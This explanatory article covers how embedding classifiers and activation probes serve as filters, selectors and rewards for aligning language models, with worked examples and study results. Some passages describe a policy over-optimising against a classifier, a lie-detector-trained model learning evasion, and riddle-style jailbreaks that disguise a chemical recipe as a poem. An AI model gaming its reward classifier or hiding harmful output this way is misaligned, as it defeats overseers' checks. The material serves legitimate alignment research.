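# Embedding classifiers as filters and rewards for aligning language models

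## How a classifier on embeddings becomes a filter or a reward

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers want the text to respect principles such as "do not deceive the user" or "do not help anyone cause harm". People cannot check millions of replies a day against these principles. One cheap substitute for human review is an embedding classifier, in which a neural network turns the text into a list of numbers and a small function turns that list into a probability that the text respects the principle.

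Developers can use that probability to throw away text that scores badly, pick the best-scoring of several drafts, or train the language model to write text that scores well. All three uses depend on the classifier's accuracy, which its builders normally measure on labelled examples. But training a model to score well also pushes it towards texts the classifier overrates, and those texts may not resemble any of the labelled examples. The main question about the method is how much of the measured accuracy the classifier keeps on text from a model trained this way.

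### Where the numbers come from

An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. Embeddings used in practice have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has to be meaningful on its own.

One source of embeddings is a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns text into vectors. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter that uses a small encoder, BAAI/bge-small-en-v1.5. An encoder can also be a large language model. The pipeline in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) uses one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In both cases, the encoder stays fixed while the classifier is trained, so many classifiers can share it. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, is an example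 of this sharing. It turns each written account of an incident into a vector of 768 numbers, then feeds that vector to six small networks that each predict a different category. The six categories could be replaced with six principles without changing the rest of the design.

The language model itself can also supply the embedding. As it processes a text, each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token, and a developer can copy some of these vectors to use as the embedding. A classifier on such activations is called a probe, and its builder has to choose which layers and tokens to use. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses the middle layer at the last token of the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also joins the activations of several layers into one longer vector.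 The language model computes these activations anyway, so the embedding requires no extra computation.

### The classifier and its errors

The simplest classifier on an embedding **e** is linear:

p = σ(w·e + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the embedding. The product w·e multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, with a total of zero giving exactly 0.5. In what follows p is the probability that the text respects the principle. (Some papers let it stand for the probability of a violation, which only flips the signs.)

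To find w and b, a developer collects texts labeled 1 for "respects the principle" or 0 for "violates it" and runs logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. Each principle needs its own labels, w and b. The classifier has few weights to fit. For example, the single-layer probe in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has 3,584 weights on a language model with 7 billion parameters.

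The labels are the hard part, because a classifier will use any regularity that separates the labelled classes. If every violating example mentions money, the classifier can learn to detect the word "money" instead of the violation. Wu and Wei guard against this with pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, one request asks which printer makes passable twenty pound notes at home, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money. For violations of a written policy, they pair the same content with a clause it breaks and with a clause it doesn't, so the classifier can't decide by topic alone. The number of labels needed varies a good deal with the underlying model. Using a larger probe that reads every layer, tested on true and false statements, Wu and Wei estimate that a model of 0.5 billion parameters needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway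 from chance to its lowest achievable error, and a model of 72 billion needs about 240.

To act on p, a developer also has to pick a threshold below which the classifier flags a text. The true positive rate is the share of violating texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Raising the threshold catches more violating texts but also flags more acceptable ones. The lie detector that Cundy and Gleave built catches about 68% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%.

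When violations are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose that 100 replies in 100,000 deceive the user. A detector that catches 91% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 91 deceptive replies and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. For this reason, when Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose thresholds for probes on Google's language model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

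Papers often summarize a classifier's performance with its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen acceptable text above a randomly chosen violating one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still have a low true positive rate when its false positive rate is low enough for the product.

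### One pair of replies, three uses

Suppose a user asks how to take the guard off a bench saw, and the model drafts two replies. Reply A explains the procedure accurately and in full. Reply B claims that most guards do not come off, which is half true, and only hints at how the others do. Let the embeddings have three numbers, A = (1, 2, 0) and B = (1, 0, 1), and let there be two classifiers with invented weights:

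- honesty: w = (2, 1, −0.5), b = −1
- avoiding harm: w = (1, −1, −1), b = 0.5

Reply A's honesty total is 2·1 + 1·2 − 0.5·0 − 1 = 3, and σ(3) is 0.95. The other totals are calculated the same way.

| | Honesty: total | Honesty: p | Avoiding harm: total | Avoiding harm: p | Sum of the two p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| Reply B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

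A filter discards or blocks text whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 on each principle, reply A fails on harm and the user gets reply B. The same rule could screen incoming prompts or candidate training documents.

In best-of-n, the model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Here n is 2, and if the score is the plain sum, the system keeps reply A, which the filter rejected. This happens because a high score for honesty can offset a low score on harm in a sum, but not when each principle has its own threshold. Doubling the weight on harm reverses the choice (1.71 for A, 1.87 for B), so somebody has to decide what the weights should be. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make that decision explicit. They score replies on separate criteria, add the scores with adjustable weights, and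 keep the best candidate for each prompt. (Their scores come from language models acting as judges, but scores from embeddings can be added the same way.) They then go beyond selection and fine-tune the model on the winning replies.

In reinforcement learning the score becomes a reward, and the function that produces it becomes a reward model. The language model under training, known as the policy, writes replies, and an algorithm adjusts it so that replies with a high reward r become more likely. Left alone, this can pull the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers usually maximise

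J = E[r] − β·KL

where E[r] is the average reward over the policy's replies and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the model it started from. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

The bench saw example shows the effect of β. Suppose the starting model writes only replies A and B, each half the time. The policy that maximises J gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). A's reward is only 0.085 higher than B's, so the policy writes A 52% of the time at β = 1, 70% at β = 0.1, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, a score difference that might be only noise in the weights therefore determines nearly every reply.

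Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of reply pairs, each with one reply marked as preferred, and trains the policy to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model does. A classifier can be used only before training, to help decide which reply in each pair is marked as preferred.

### Why not ask a large model?

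A developer could instead give a large language model each reply and the written principle, and ask it to judge whether the reply complies. The usual objection is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost, and they say their preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model judges. However, that probe is more complex than the linear formula above. Its weighted test error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. A plain linear probe that averages over all tokens had an error of 6.18%, and it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the effect of a few harmful lines.

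The classifier is also fast to run and train. In *Reflex-Guard*, the embedding takes about 35 milliseconds per request and the logistic regression adds about 3, so checking another principle using the same embedding should add about 3 more. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on ready-made embeddings in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning a language model of 2 billion parameters as a reward model took 4,755 seconds on a graphics card.

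A reward model trained on overall preferences returns a single number, and Gaebler and colleagues object that this number hides which considerations produced it. If each principle has its own score, people can read, debate and reweight the scores one at a time.

The first drawback of a classifier is that it doesn't use the written principle directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns only from labelled examples, so the developer must retrain it when the policy changes. A reasoning judge takes the policy as part of its input, so the developer can rewrite a clause and apply it at once.

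The developer also gives up reasoning about context, and only part of that loss is easy to repair. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the user sets a riddle and the model answers in its terms, so that a recipe for hydrochloric acid reads like a poem about "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The reply looks innocent on its own, but a classifier might catch it if the prompt and reply are embedded together. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is harder to detect because a reply that agrees with the user isn't necessarily sycophantic. Gaebler and colleagues test for it by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, having the model answer again, and comparing the two replies. A classifier that sees only one reply can't make that comparison, however good its embedding.

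A large judge model is not necessarily reliable, and a small classifier can be more accurate on the kind of text it was trained for. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified texts under several policies at once and got every label right for only 46.3% of them. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which a linear probe with 5,377 parameters detected harmful prompts better than general-purpose language models did. The large judge does better on new policies and on cases that require reasoning.

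### How hard each kind of evidence presses on the classifier

When a classifier is tested on a fixed collection of labelled texts, nobody has written or chosen those texts for the score they would get. A true positive rate of 91% in such a test shows only that the classifier catches 91% of the positive examples among texts of that sort.

Selecting replies by classifier score can favor those the classifier overrates. If it greatly overrates one reply in a thousand, a single draw from the model has a 0.1% chance of producing such a reply, which would hardly show in a test. With 500 draws, the chance of getting at least one rises to 39%, and if it outscores the good replies, the user receives it. However, keeping the highest-scoring of n replies (best-of-n) can make any given reply at most n times as likely as before. A filter that discards little has an even smaller effect, since it leaves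 the relative frequencies of the remaining texts unchanged.

Training has no such limit. A policy that earns a high reward for a rare, overrated reply will write it more often, and after enough steps may write little else. Only β or the developer's decision to stop limits this. The result is over-optimisation, where raising the score further makes the text worse by the standard the score was meant to measure. The amount of pressure also depends on the training method. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, while reinforcement learning lets the policy try new ones and discover which score well. Cundy and Gleave treat this exploration as one of the factors that decide whether a model trained with a lie detector becomes honest. If the classifier is a probe, training the model can also change the activations that the probe depends on.

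## Tests on labelled text: how well embeddings separate moral principles

An embedding classifier can detect violations of a principle only if the encoder puts violating and acceptable texts in different regions of the embedding space. Most encoders learn from ordinary text and aren't designed to represent honesty or harm, so researchers have tested whether this separation exists. They embed texts that people have already judged and measure how well a simple function of the embedding reproduces the judgements.

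### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). They looked for a single direction from wrong to right in the embeddings of BERT, a language model trained on books and the English Wikipedia. They used an earlier scoring method to help pick 54 verbs, ranging from very bad (kill, murder) through neutral (go, dream) to very good (congratulate, welcome). They put each verb into question templates such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", embedded the questions, and averaged the embeddings for each verb to get one vector.

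They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If **m** is the unit vector along that direction, a new phrase with embedding **u** gets the score u·m. This is the linear formula from the previous section with m as the weights and no shift or sigmoid. Dividing by the absolute value of the score for "kill people", the most extreme phrase, puts all scores between −1 and 1.

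The direction explains 25.64% of the variance among the verb vectors. Schramowski and colleagues concede that this could look low, but argue that the other leading components have little to do with right and wrong. When they used the Universal Sentence Encoder instead, the top component explained only 12.11% and the next 7.86%, so no single direction stood out.

The choice of verbs also matters a great deal. When the team drew verbs at random, the top component explained 14.73% of the variance on average, and its scores had at best a moderate correlation with human judgements. So BERT's embeddings of verbs don't vary along a moral axis by default. Somebody first has to pick verbs that span good and bad, which is a form of labelling, though picking 54 verbs takes very little work.

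To validate the direction, the team put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students in Darmstadt and to 234 people recruited online from ten countries. A human score of 1 means that everyone said yes, and −1 that everyone said no. BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online group's. Squaring those figures gives about 0.61 and 0.62, so a straight-line fit leaves nearly two fifths of the variation in human answers unexplained. Some of the misses are large:

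| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction handles some context well. It puts "killing time" on the acceptable side and "killing people" at the far end of the unacceptable side, although the phrases share a verb. But it scores "eating meat" at −0.6, almost as bad as "eating humans". The online group scored eating meat at 0.8, which means that nine in ten people said yes.

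A second test used 966 pairs of short statements that differ in a detail which changes their morality, such as firing a gun at a paper target or at a person. The direction picked the better statement in 84.16% of pairs, with no training on that dataset. (Schramowski and colleagues also used it to filter a language model's output as it wrote.)

### The ETHICS dataset and a direction for wellbeing

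Those pairs come from ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built to test language models on moral judgement. It has five parts: commonsense morality, deontology (duties and valid excuses), justice, virtue, and utilitarianism. *EALM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts 134,420 examples, 95,848 of them for training. The rest form an ordinary test set and a "hard" one.

In the utilitarian part, the task is to choose the more pleasant of two situations. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) used these pairs to test whether newer embeddings contain a direction for wellbeing. The researchers embedded the scenarios, ran principal component analysis, and kept only the first component. Logistic regression then only had to learn from the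 labels which end of the component is the pleasant one.

With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction was correct on 73.7% of test pairs, compared with 74.6% for a version of BERT fine-tuned on the ETHICS training data. That is impressive for a method that uses the labels so little, but BERT was a weak baseline by then. Delphi, a model trained specifically for moral judgement, gets 84.9% on the same part of ETHICS in the results that Yu and colleagues collect.

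The 73.7% is also the best result from a search over 14 encoders and seven ways of phrasing the prompt. Choosing the best result by its test score inflates that score, but with about 5,000 test pairs the standard error is only 0.6 percentage points, so luck probably adds a point or two at most. More importantly, the figure comes from a "paired" mode, which analyses the differences between the embeddings of the two scenarios, and some prompts put both scenarios into one text. When Freire and colleagues embedded and analysed the scenarios one by one, the best accuracy was 68.4%. A filter usually scores one reply at a time, so 68.4% is probably the better guide to how well it would work.

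Accuracy rose with the number of embedding components, levelled off somewhere between 10 and 50, and didn't improve past 100. Larger encoders weren't reliably better, and a prompt that improved results with one encoder could worsen them with another.

### One axis or several

A single direction can only rank texts from better to worse. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, object that moral judgement can't be reduced to one scale. In a debate on immigration, one person appeals to fairness (everyone should have equal opportunities) and another to loyalty (our identity needs protecting). They may agree on what each argument is about and still reach opposite verdicts, because they weigh the two values differently. A single score combines the values using fixed weights and doesn't show how much each contributed.

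The loss matters to a developer for a more practical reason. In the bench saw example from the previous section, one reply was more honest and the other was less likely to cause harm, but scoring them on one moral axis removes that difference. In a similar labelled example from Yu and colleagues, somebody sells a fake painting to pay for their sick mother's treatment. Their annotators marked this acceptable under utilitarianism and unacceptable under the other four headings.

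Schramowski and colleagues' axis has the advantage of a graded score, which can place lying and physical assault at different distances from zero, while a binary label for "immoral" treats them alike. But the score doesn't show which principle a text violates, and a developer who wants an honesty classifier needs that information.

Park and colleagues instead reshape the embedding so that different values occupy different regions. They take the values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory with five foundations, each pairing a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Their data are 35,108 tweets that annotators had marked with these ten labels or as non-moral.

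The training method is contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. For a text i with embedding h_i and a related text with embedding h_i⁺, the loss is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over the related text and the other texts in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the related text is much closer to text i than the others are.

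Three invented tweets illustrate how the loss works. In the reference, the staff of a care home drove off and left the residents in the flood (harm, betrayal). In the positive example, a coach sold out his own players and one of them got hurt (harm, betrayal). In the negative example, neighbours stayed through the flood to carry the old people out (care, loyalty). An ordinary encoder may well put the two flood tweets closer together because they share a subject. If the reference has a similarity of 0.5 with the negative and 0.3 with the positive, then with τ = 0.1 and only these texts in the sum, the loss is −log(e³ / (e³ + e⁵)), or about 2.13. If training lowers the similarity with the negative to 0.2 and raises the similarity with the positive to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.02. Over thousands of such triples, the encoder learns to give less weight to the flood and more to the betrayal.

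For half of the training data, Park and colleagues chose tweets with the opposite virtue or vice as negatives, as in the example. For the other half, they took tweets from different foundations, so that the embeddings for harm and betrayal would also move away from those for, say, cheating and purity.

On the training tweets, the average similarity between two tweets about care rose to 0.81, compared with 0.05 between a tweet about care and one about cheating. Held-out tweets showed much the same pattern. Neither the encoder without this training nor one that Park and colleagues trained contrastively without labels showed visible clusters for the ten labels. In the version trained without labels, the positive example is the same tweet encoded a second time with small random changes inside the network, and the negative is a random other tweet. This teaches the encoder to tell tweets apart,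 but not to group tweets on different topics, such as a flood and a football team, by the moral principle they share.

Park and colleagues' test on a separate dictionary of moral words shows the need for labels more clearly. They sorted the words into ten clusters by their embeddings and measured purity, the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster. Purity was 0.71 for the encoder trained on labels, 0.56 for the off-the-shelf encoder and 0.45 for the one trained without labels, so contrastive training without labels lowered purity. When they let the data determine the number of clusters, two clusters fit the off-the-shelf encoder's words best. That fits Schramowski and colleagues' finding that an encoder learns a rough division into dos and don'ts from ordinary text, but people had to supply the finer distinctions through labels.

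The labelled encoder learned some unintended associations. Tweets about care and tweets about purity were fairly close, apparently because both mention God, often in messages about Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal had a similarity of 0.51 with subversion, compared with 0.58 with itself, and tweets with these two labels shared words like "Obama" and "protest". Betrayal and subversion were just as close on the dictionary words, so either the concepts are closely related or the encoder carried the association over from the politics of its training data. In either case, classifiers for betrayal and subversion on this embedding would tend to make the same mistakes.

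### Giving the encoder the principle

All these methods fix the list of values before training. Yu and colleagues instead give the encoder a description of the principle along with the text to be judged. This could address the weakness, described in the previous section, that an ordinary classifier learns from examples and doesn't use the written rule.

They first turned ETHICS into a uniform set of questions. For example, a statement about what somebody deserves is now followed by a question about whether it is consistent with the principles of justice. One model can then train on all five parts at once. For DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, this raised accuracy from 88.2% to 90.5% on the ordinary test set and from 73.4% to 78.4% on the hard one.

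Next they added a one-paragraph description of the principle. Appending it to the input didn't help, and accuracy on the hard set fell to 77.6%. Their own design, EALM, encodes the text and the description together, then passes both through two layers of cross-attention, where the representation of each word in the description draws on the words of the text, and vice versa. EALM reached 79.5% accuracy on the hard set and 91.2% on the ordinary one.

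So most of the improvement came from the short questions and the merged training data, and the elaborate use of the description added about one point. EALM also retrains the encoder, so a developer who wants to reuse one fixed embedding for many principles can't count on these accuracies. The ETHICS tests use the same five principles as the training and don't show whether EALM could apply a sixth from its description alone, which is what a developer with a newly rewritten policy would need.

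### Value embeddings and the strength of a value

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrastive method of earlier work and covers more values. It starts from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small modern encoder, and draws on four theories: Schwartz's psychology of basic values, Moral Foundations Theory, the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, and a three-part classification of human rights. Each theory except Ross's is hierarchical. In Schwartz's, for instance, self-transcendence contains benevolence, which contains caring.

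They compute a contrastive loss at every level of the hierarchy and average the results. Two texts count as related at a given level if they share a branch down to that level and both support the value or both oppose it. The loss therefore pulls texts about caring and dependability together as examples of benevolence, but at the lowest level it groups each text only with others about the same value. A second training stage uses 274 shared reference concepts to place the theories in a common space.

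The resulting embedding, which Kim and colleagues call HiVES, beats the original Qwen encoder and an earlier value embedding by more than 20% at ranking pairs of texts by how closely their values are related, and its similarities correlate more than 50% better with the labels. So training on value labels still improved a modern encoder considerably. But these measures describe the geometry of the embedding and don't translate into the true and false positive rates of a classifier for a particular principle, which a developer would want to know before setting a threshold.

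Kim and colleagues also wanted to measure how strongly a text expresses a value, since a mild preference for tradition and a demand for strict obedience differ in more than degree of confidence. When they asked several language models to rate texts from −10 to 10, the ratings changed sign between models for 48% of texts. When the models instead ranked a handful of texts against each other, the sign changed for 29%. The rankings also agreed better with human labels on which of two texts expressed the value more strongly (84.2%, against 77.4% for the ratings).

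The Plackett–Luce model combines many small rankings into one scale. It gives each text a strength θ and treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the chance of choosing a text next is exp(θ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over the texts still left. For three texts with strengths 2, 1 and 0, the chance of that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%. Fitting θ to all the observed rankings gives the scale. In a study with 25 human evaluators, the resulting scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by single models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

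Language models, not HiVES, produce the intensity scores by reading the texts. The scores could be used to train a small function that predicts from a text's embedding whether the text supports a value and how strongly. Even the best such function would be limited by the 29% of cases where the judges disagreed on the sign of the score.

### Choosing and wording the principles

People have to decide how to state a principle before they can label texts with it. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. They collected 185 principles from AI companies, public consultations and psychology, and rewrote each as an instruction of the form "Choose the response that …". A language model, Llama-3-8B, then applied every principle to 1,800 conversations, each with two candidate replies and a record of which one people had preferred.

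The model's choice matched the human choice 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best principle, on close caregiving, reached 62.5%, and the worst, which tells the assistant not to form relationships with users, reached 51.1%. Low agreement doesn't mean a principle is bad. The rule against giving financial advice scored 51.3%, but few conversations concern money, and the rule gives the judge no basis for choosing in the rest. With agreement this low, however, general human preferences can't serve as ready-made labels for a specific principle.

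Principles worded as things a reply should do matched people's judgments more often than those worded as things it should avoid, with an odds ratio of 1.27. That ratio would raise agreement from 55% to about 61%, a smaller increase than the 27% rise in likelihood that the paper describes. Principles about actions did very slightly better than principles about character.

After fine-tuning, the pattern seemed to reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on choices made under 58 of Anthropic's principles, then had a judge compare its replies with those of the untuned model, one principle at a time. The trained model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 25% on putting humanity first. They suggest that models follow concrete prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. That may be right, but the principles differ in subject as well as wording. The principle with the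 lowest win rate, on ethical sensitivity, is worded as something to avoid, and a couple of the ten best are worded positively.

If a language model labels the training texts, a vaguely worded principle yields noisy labels, and the embedding classifier learns the noise along with the principle. *Towards Better Value Principles for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tests for a set of principles: whether it covers unforeseen situations, whether it gives precise guidance in each, and whether its principles avoid contradicting each other. A short list is hard to make both broad and precise, so the paper's method, HiVaP, arranges principles in a hierarchy and retrieves the ones that suit the situation. The paper reports that this improves alignment. A developer could similarly run only the relevant embedding classifiers on each text, though retrieving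 the wrong ones would introduce a new source of error.

### Whose judgements the labels record

Labels record what particular people thought of particular texts, however carefully a developer words the principle. Schramowski and colleagues' two groups differed on some questions. The students were evenly split on eating meat, while the online group overwhelmingly approved. The students mostly rejected having a gun for self-defence, while the online group was divided. Yet BERT's correlation with the two groups was almost identical, because most of the 117 questions were ones that nearly everyone agrees on. A good overall correlation can therefore hide a consistent bias on the questions that people argue about.

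Other datasets draw on narrower sources or remove disagreement between annotators. The wellbeing labels in ETHICS take the perspective of a typical person from the United States. The tweets in Park and colleagues' study are in English and mostly about American events. Annotators often disagreed about them, so the dataset's makers settled each label by majority vote. For their own small dataset, Yu and colleagues removed highly political scenarios and then kept only those where at least 90% of the votes agreed. Kim and colleagues use a panel of seven language models to assign most labels and ask people to decide when the panel can't agree. If the models learned from similar text, they may agree for reasons that have little to do with the views of the population a developer wants to serve.

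Pluralists reply that people can agree on which values a text appeals to even when they disagree about whether it is right. Someone who favours open borders and someone who opposes them can both recognise an appeal to loyalty. If the classifier identifies the values in a text, each community can weigh them for itself, and the developer no longer has to find one population whose moral judgements apply to everyone.

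This helps, but people evidently disagree about descriptions too, since the tweet annotators were describing the text and their agreement was low. The list of values also comes from a theory, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary they used to check their embedding rests on Western, educated and relatively rich samples. Kim and colleagues draw on four theories and extend their framework to Buddhist values and to Chinese, Korean and Arabic, which gives more options but doesn't settle who chooses among them.

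Park and colleagues suggest improving classifiers by training them on every annotator's label, not just the majority's. A classifier could then identify texts that divide opinion. They leave this to future work and limit their claims to describing how people make moral judgements. Schramowski and colleagues likewise warn against using their scores as advice on what is right. A developer who uses such a score as a filter or reward goes beyond both groups' stated limits by turning a description of some people's judgements into a rule for what the model may write.

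### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Even if a developer accepts the labels, held-out accuracy only measures performance on texts from the same source as the training data, often by the same writers and with the same habits of phrasing. The hard test set in ETHICS, which contains examples chosen to be difficult for models, gives a rough idea of how much performance can drop on other texts. EALM's accuracy on commonsense morality falls from 93.3% to 67.5%, and its overall error rate rises from 8.8% to 20.5%. Text from a model trained against a classifier could be harder still.

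The test texts are also very different from the texts that a filter or reward would score. The tests use two-word phrases, tweets, and one- or two-sentence scenarios in which somebody describes what they did. A chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs and contain only one misleading sentence, and what counts as misleading depends on the user's question.

These tests also miss rare errors. With 966 pairs, the 95% margin of error around Schramowski and colleagues' 84.16% accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points either way. Selection and training can exploit a flaw that appears in one case in a thousand, but such a flaw would change the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

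Accuracy also misses errors that don't cross the threshold. In the table above, BERT gives "killing time" 0.4 and "helping old people" 0.1. People approve of both and both scores are positive, so both count as correct when the test is only whether an action is acceptable. But a system that keeps the highest-scoring option would choose killing time over helping old people.

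## Building a reward score from a fixed embedding

Yes-or-no labels can train a classifier to sort texts into two groups, but they don't rank the texts within each group. A reward also has to rank acceptable replies, so developers usually train it on preference pairs, in which a person or a judge model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. A fixed embedding can work as well for such a reward as it does for a classifier.

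The figures below all measure how well a score agrees with labels on fixed collections of texts, before any language model has trained to raise that score. This accuracy can mislead even when the score is used only for selection. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a linear function on frozen embeddings of images and text, reports that higher accuracy on preference pairs doesn't always mean better choices among several candidates.

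### From preference pairs to a score

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that the chance of somebody preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A small function called the head computes the reward score r from the embedding. Training adjusts only the head's weights, to minimise the average of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred reply and the other reply. This loss is log 2 (about 0.69) when the scores are equal, and it approaches zero as r⁺ − r⁻ grows.

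With a linear head, r = w·e, the difference r_A − r_B is w·(e_A − e_B), so training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. The bench saw replies had the embeddings A = (1, 2, 0) and B = (1, 0, 1), which differ by (0, 2, −1). If w = (2, 1, −0.5), the scores differ by 2.5, and σ(2.5) gives a 92% chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is 0.08 if the rater preferred A, and the weights barely change, but it is 2.58 if the rater preferred B, and they change a lot. The first number is the same in both embeddings, so this pair provides no information about the first weight.

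The shift b from the classifier formula drops out because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, this leaves the zero of the reward scale undetermined. The zero can even vary from one prompt to the next, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares replies to one prompt. But a filter needs a threshold, and a developer can't set one from preference pairs alone.

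The head can also be a small neural network. The one in *OR Else* has about a million weights and takes the last-token activations of a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model as input. After training on 8,000 pairs, it matched the labels on only 60–61% of those same pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

No head can fit every set of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores reproduce all three choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) suggests that a richer embedding can make this problem worse. In its experiments with pretrained sentence embeddings, as the number of dimensions grew, the loss from the embedding's coarseness fell, but the loss from fitting all the comparisons with one score rose. An intermediate number of dimensions may therefore work best.

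*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues for freezing the embedding because the language model has already learned general representations from a huge amount of text, whereas the head learns only from preference data. It also cites earlier work in which retraining just the last layer on a smaller dataset made networks more robust. The head still needs to be trained on preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) tested a reward with no trained head, which scored a reply by how similar its embedding was to that of a reference reply. Even with OpenAI's strongest embedding model, this reward predicted preferences significantly worse than the paper's own trained reward model.

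### A small head against a trained language model

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using small heads that train in seconds. They took 40,000 prompts for each of two tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, from a public Anthropic dataset. Three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) wrote ten replies to each prompt, and Gemma 2B produced the embeddings, each with 2,048 numbers.

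On these embeddings the team trained two kinds of head, a neural network with fewer than 0.6 million weights and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The competitors were GPT-2 and Gemma 2B themselves, trained as reward models on the text. (Gemma 2B trained through a low-rank method that learns a small set of added weights, so it wasn't a full retraining.)

The team used existing reward models instead of human raters, so a good result here means agreement with another model, not with people. They also mislabelled some pairs on purpose, varying the error rate from about 5% to about 45% and the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000.

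The small heads beat GPT-2 in every setting and varied less from run to run. They matched the trained Gemma 2B on harmlessness throughout. On helpfulness, they did as well or better when labels were few or very noisy, but fell further behind as the labels became cleaner and more numerous. This is about what one would expect, because a head with few weights is less able to fit wrong labels but can't recover a distinction that the embedding doesn't contain. A trainable language model can learn to represent that distinction.

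That result is encouraging for a developer with a few thousand uncertain labels for a new principle. With many good labels, the frozen embedding limits how accurate the score can be. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) tries to get more out of few labels by creating artificial preference pairs in the embedding space, without writing new text. It reports that a small head trained on real and artificial pairs outperformed a fully fine-tuned reward model trained with extra text pairs, and used far fewer resources.

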